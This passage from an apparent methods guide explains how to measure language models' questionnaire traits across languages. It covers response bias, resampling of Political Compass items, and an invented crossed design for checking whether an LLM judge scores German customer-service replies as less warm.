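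Five models may also provide less evidence than five independent respondents, since many models share training data or derive from the same parent model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers such relationships from the first characters models produce when continuing a set of texts. Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) gives each language family a shared term in the statistical model and each language its own term. Researchers could do the same for model families, though they would need many families to estimate the family terms well.

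Factor analysis also needs respondents who differ from each other, and one model's repeated answers hardly do. In their 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues couldn't run one on answers collected without personas or other prompts to vary them, even at higher randomness settings. Personas create the necessary variety, but the analysis then describes how a model plays characters. (It didn't recover the five human factors in that case either.)

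Even with enough models, the factor may not be the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared them with 20,993 people. People who agree more with "I worry about things" tend to agree less with "I keep my cool", and across the five traits such oppositely worded items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The answering habits described earlier, which the study calls response bias, explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent between people.

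This matters for invariance because, if all the items are positively worded, a habit of agreeing raises all the answers together in both languages. The questionnaire could then pass every test in the table of levels while measuring only how readily models agree, not extraversion. Passing would show only that it measures the same thing in both languages.

Fortunately, Meyer and colleagues' method for separating trait and bias doesn't need a factor analysis. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

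trait = 3 + (average of positive items − average of reversed items) / 2

bias = (average of positive items + average of reversed items) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model's raw answers, before anyone flips the reversed items, average 4.2 on positive items and 2.6 on reversed ones in English, and 3.9 and 2.3 in German. The trait is 3.8 in both languages, while the bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A questionnaire with only positive items would have shown the trait as 0.3 lower in German. The calculation assumes that translation didn't change either kind of item, so it works best with versions that psychologists have already tested on people.

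### What researchers can do with a few models

Lin recommends choosing the analysis according to what the study is meant to show. If the study describes one model, repeated runs are a legitimate sample of that model's answers. If it generalises to other models, each model should count once, for example by averaging its runs. With about 20 or more models, a multilevel model can include every answer and estimate separately how much varies between models, items and runs. With fewer than five models, Lin advises treating the results as a description of those models only.

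Researchers can often generalise over items more easily than over models. Each German item has an English partner, so they can subtract one answer from the other and study the differences. They can also draw items at random from the questionnaire, allowing repeats, and recalculate the shift between languages thousands of times. If the shift often disappears, it depends on a few items.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) asked whether conclusions about models' political attitudes change when the language or the wording changes. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, four times each, and calculated an economic and a social score. They say this isn't a full test of measurement invariance.

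In 13 of 30 comparisons between languages, the shift held up when the items were resampled. When new DeepL translations replaced the official Spanish and French versions, 12 of those 13 shifts kept their direction and still held up, so the official translations alone can't explain the differences.

As a harder test, the researchers reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.13 points further right in Spanish than in English, on a scale from −10 to 10. With the new wording, it was 0.03 points further left. GPT-4o's economic scores were almost the same in Spanish and English with the official wording, but with the new wording its Spanish score was 1.91 points further left.

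Spanish probably looks further left because of the English version. For four of the five models, rewording the English statements moved the economic score to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, which would make Spanish look further left even if the Spanish answers hadn't changed. Anyone who varies only the German wording and compares it with a single English version could make the same mistake, because the English wording is just as arbitrary.

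The study didn't test models in German, but it reviews others that did, and their findings conflict. One found that models gave more progressive answers in German than in other European languages. Another, by Weeber and colleagues, used 239 statements from voting advice websites and found hardly any differences between German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. They compared languages only in the six of 15 models that passed their robustness checks, so some of the language effects in other studies may come from models whose answers change with any rewording.

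### A crossed design for German tone

Researchers testing a judge model that scores tone can vary the language of the text and the language of the instructions separately. In an invented example, a company has a team translate 100 English customer-service replies into German. A judge model then scores the warmth of both versions from 1 to 5, once with English instructions and once with German instructions.

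| | English instructions | German instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| German text | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.35 | |

A simple comparison of all-English with all-German would give a drop of 0.7. The table divides it into two parts:

- text effect: 3.2 − 3.7 = −0.5
- instruction effect: 3.35 − 3.55 = −0.2

German instructions lower the score by 0.2 for both kinds of text, so the effects of instruction language and text language add up. If German instructions lowered the score only for German texts, the averages would not show this, and the company should look at the four scores separately.

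The text effect may arise because the translations are less warm than the originals, or because the judge scores German text lower for the same warmth. To find out, the company asks bilingual raters to score the same replies. They rate the German versions 0.4 points less warm, which leaves −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1 as the judge's effect.

Of the total drop of 0.7, 0.4 comes from the texts, 0.2 from the German instructions and 0.1 from the judge's treatment of German. These results don't show that a chatbot is colder to German customers, because no chatbot wrote anything in German. To find out, the company would have to collect real German replies and have the same raters score them.

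It could also translate those German replies into English, as suggested earlier for the chatbots' answers about brands. If translation generally weakens warmth, the replies should lose some of it in English. If they gain warmth instead, the difference probably comes from the languages or from how people use the scale.

### How certain are the 0.2 and the 0.1?

The company should run the judge several times, but random variation between runs matters less than its other problems. If a single score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 100 texts and five runs each, the average in one cell of the table has a random error of only 0.5 / √500 ≈ 0.02. More runs would make the average look more precise without showing whether another wording would have changed it.

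Rewording the instructions is more useful. Suppose the company writes three versions in each language, and the average scores are 3.63, 3.55 and 3.47 in English and 3.45, 3.35 and 3.25 in German. The averages for the two languages still differ by 0.2, but so do the highest and lowest German scores. Every English score is higher than every German one, but if language made no difference, six scores would still separate completely by language, in one direction or the other, in 2 of 20 possible arrangements, or 10 percent of the time. With four wordings per language, the chance would be 2 in 70, or about 3 percent. The wordings should be written independently, since three light edits of one translation would share its mistakes.

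The raters also add uncertainty. Suppose six raters find text effects of −0.7, −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The average is −0.4, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.6 to −0.2. The remaining effect, attributed to the judge, could then be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.1. The company therefore can't conclude that its judge is biased against German, only that a large bias is unlikely, which may be enough.

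Raters who see both versions of a reply side by side may give them the same score to be consistent, which would make the text effect look too small. It is better to give each rater a random half of the replies in English and the other half in German. The group should include both native German speakers and native English speakers, because the Wikipedia study suggested that people may judge tone less reliably in their second language.

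The company should compare the judge's scores with the raters' reply by reply, within each language, because their averages could match even if the judge marks down every "du" while the raters object to missing apologies. The judge should agree with the raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. The company should first read the replies with the largest disagreements. If most of them contain "du", the rubric probably needs a clearer rule on forms of address.
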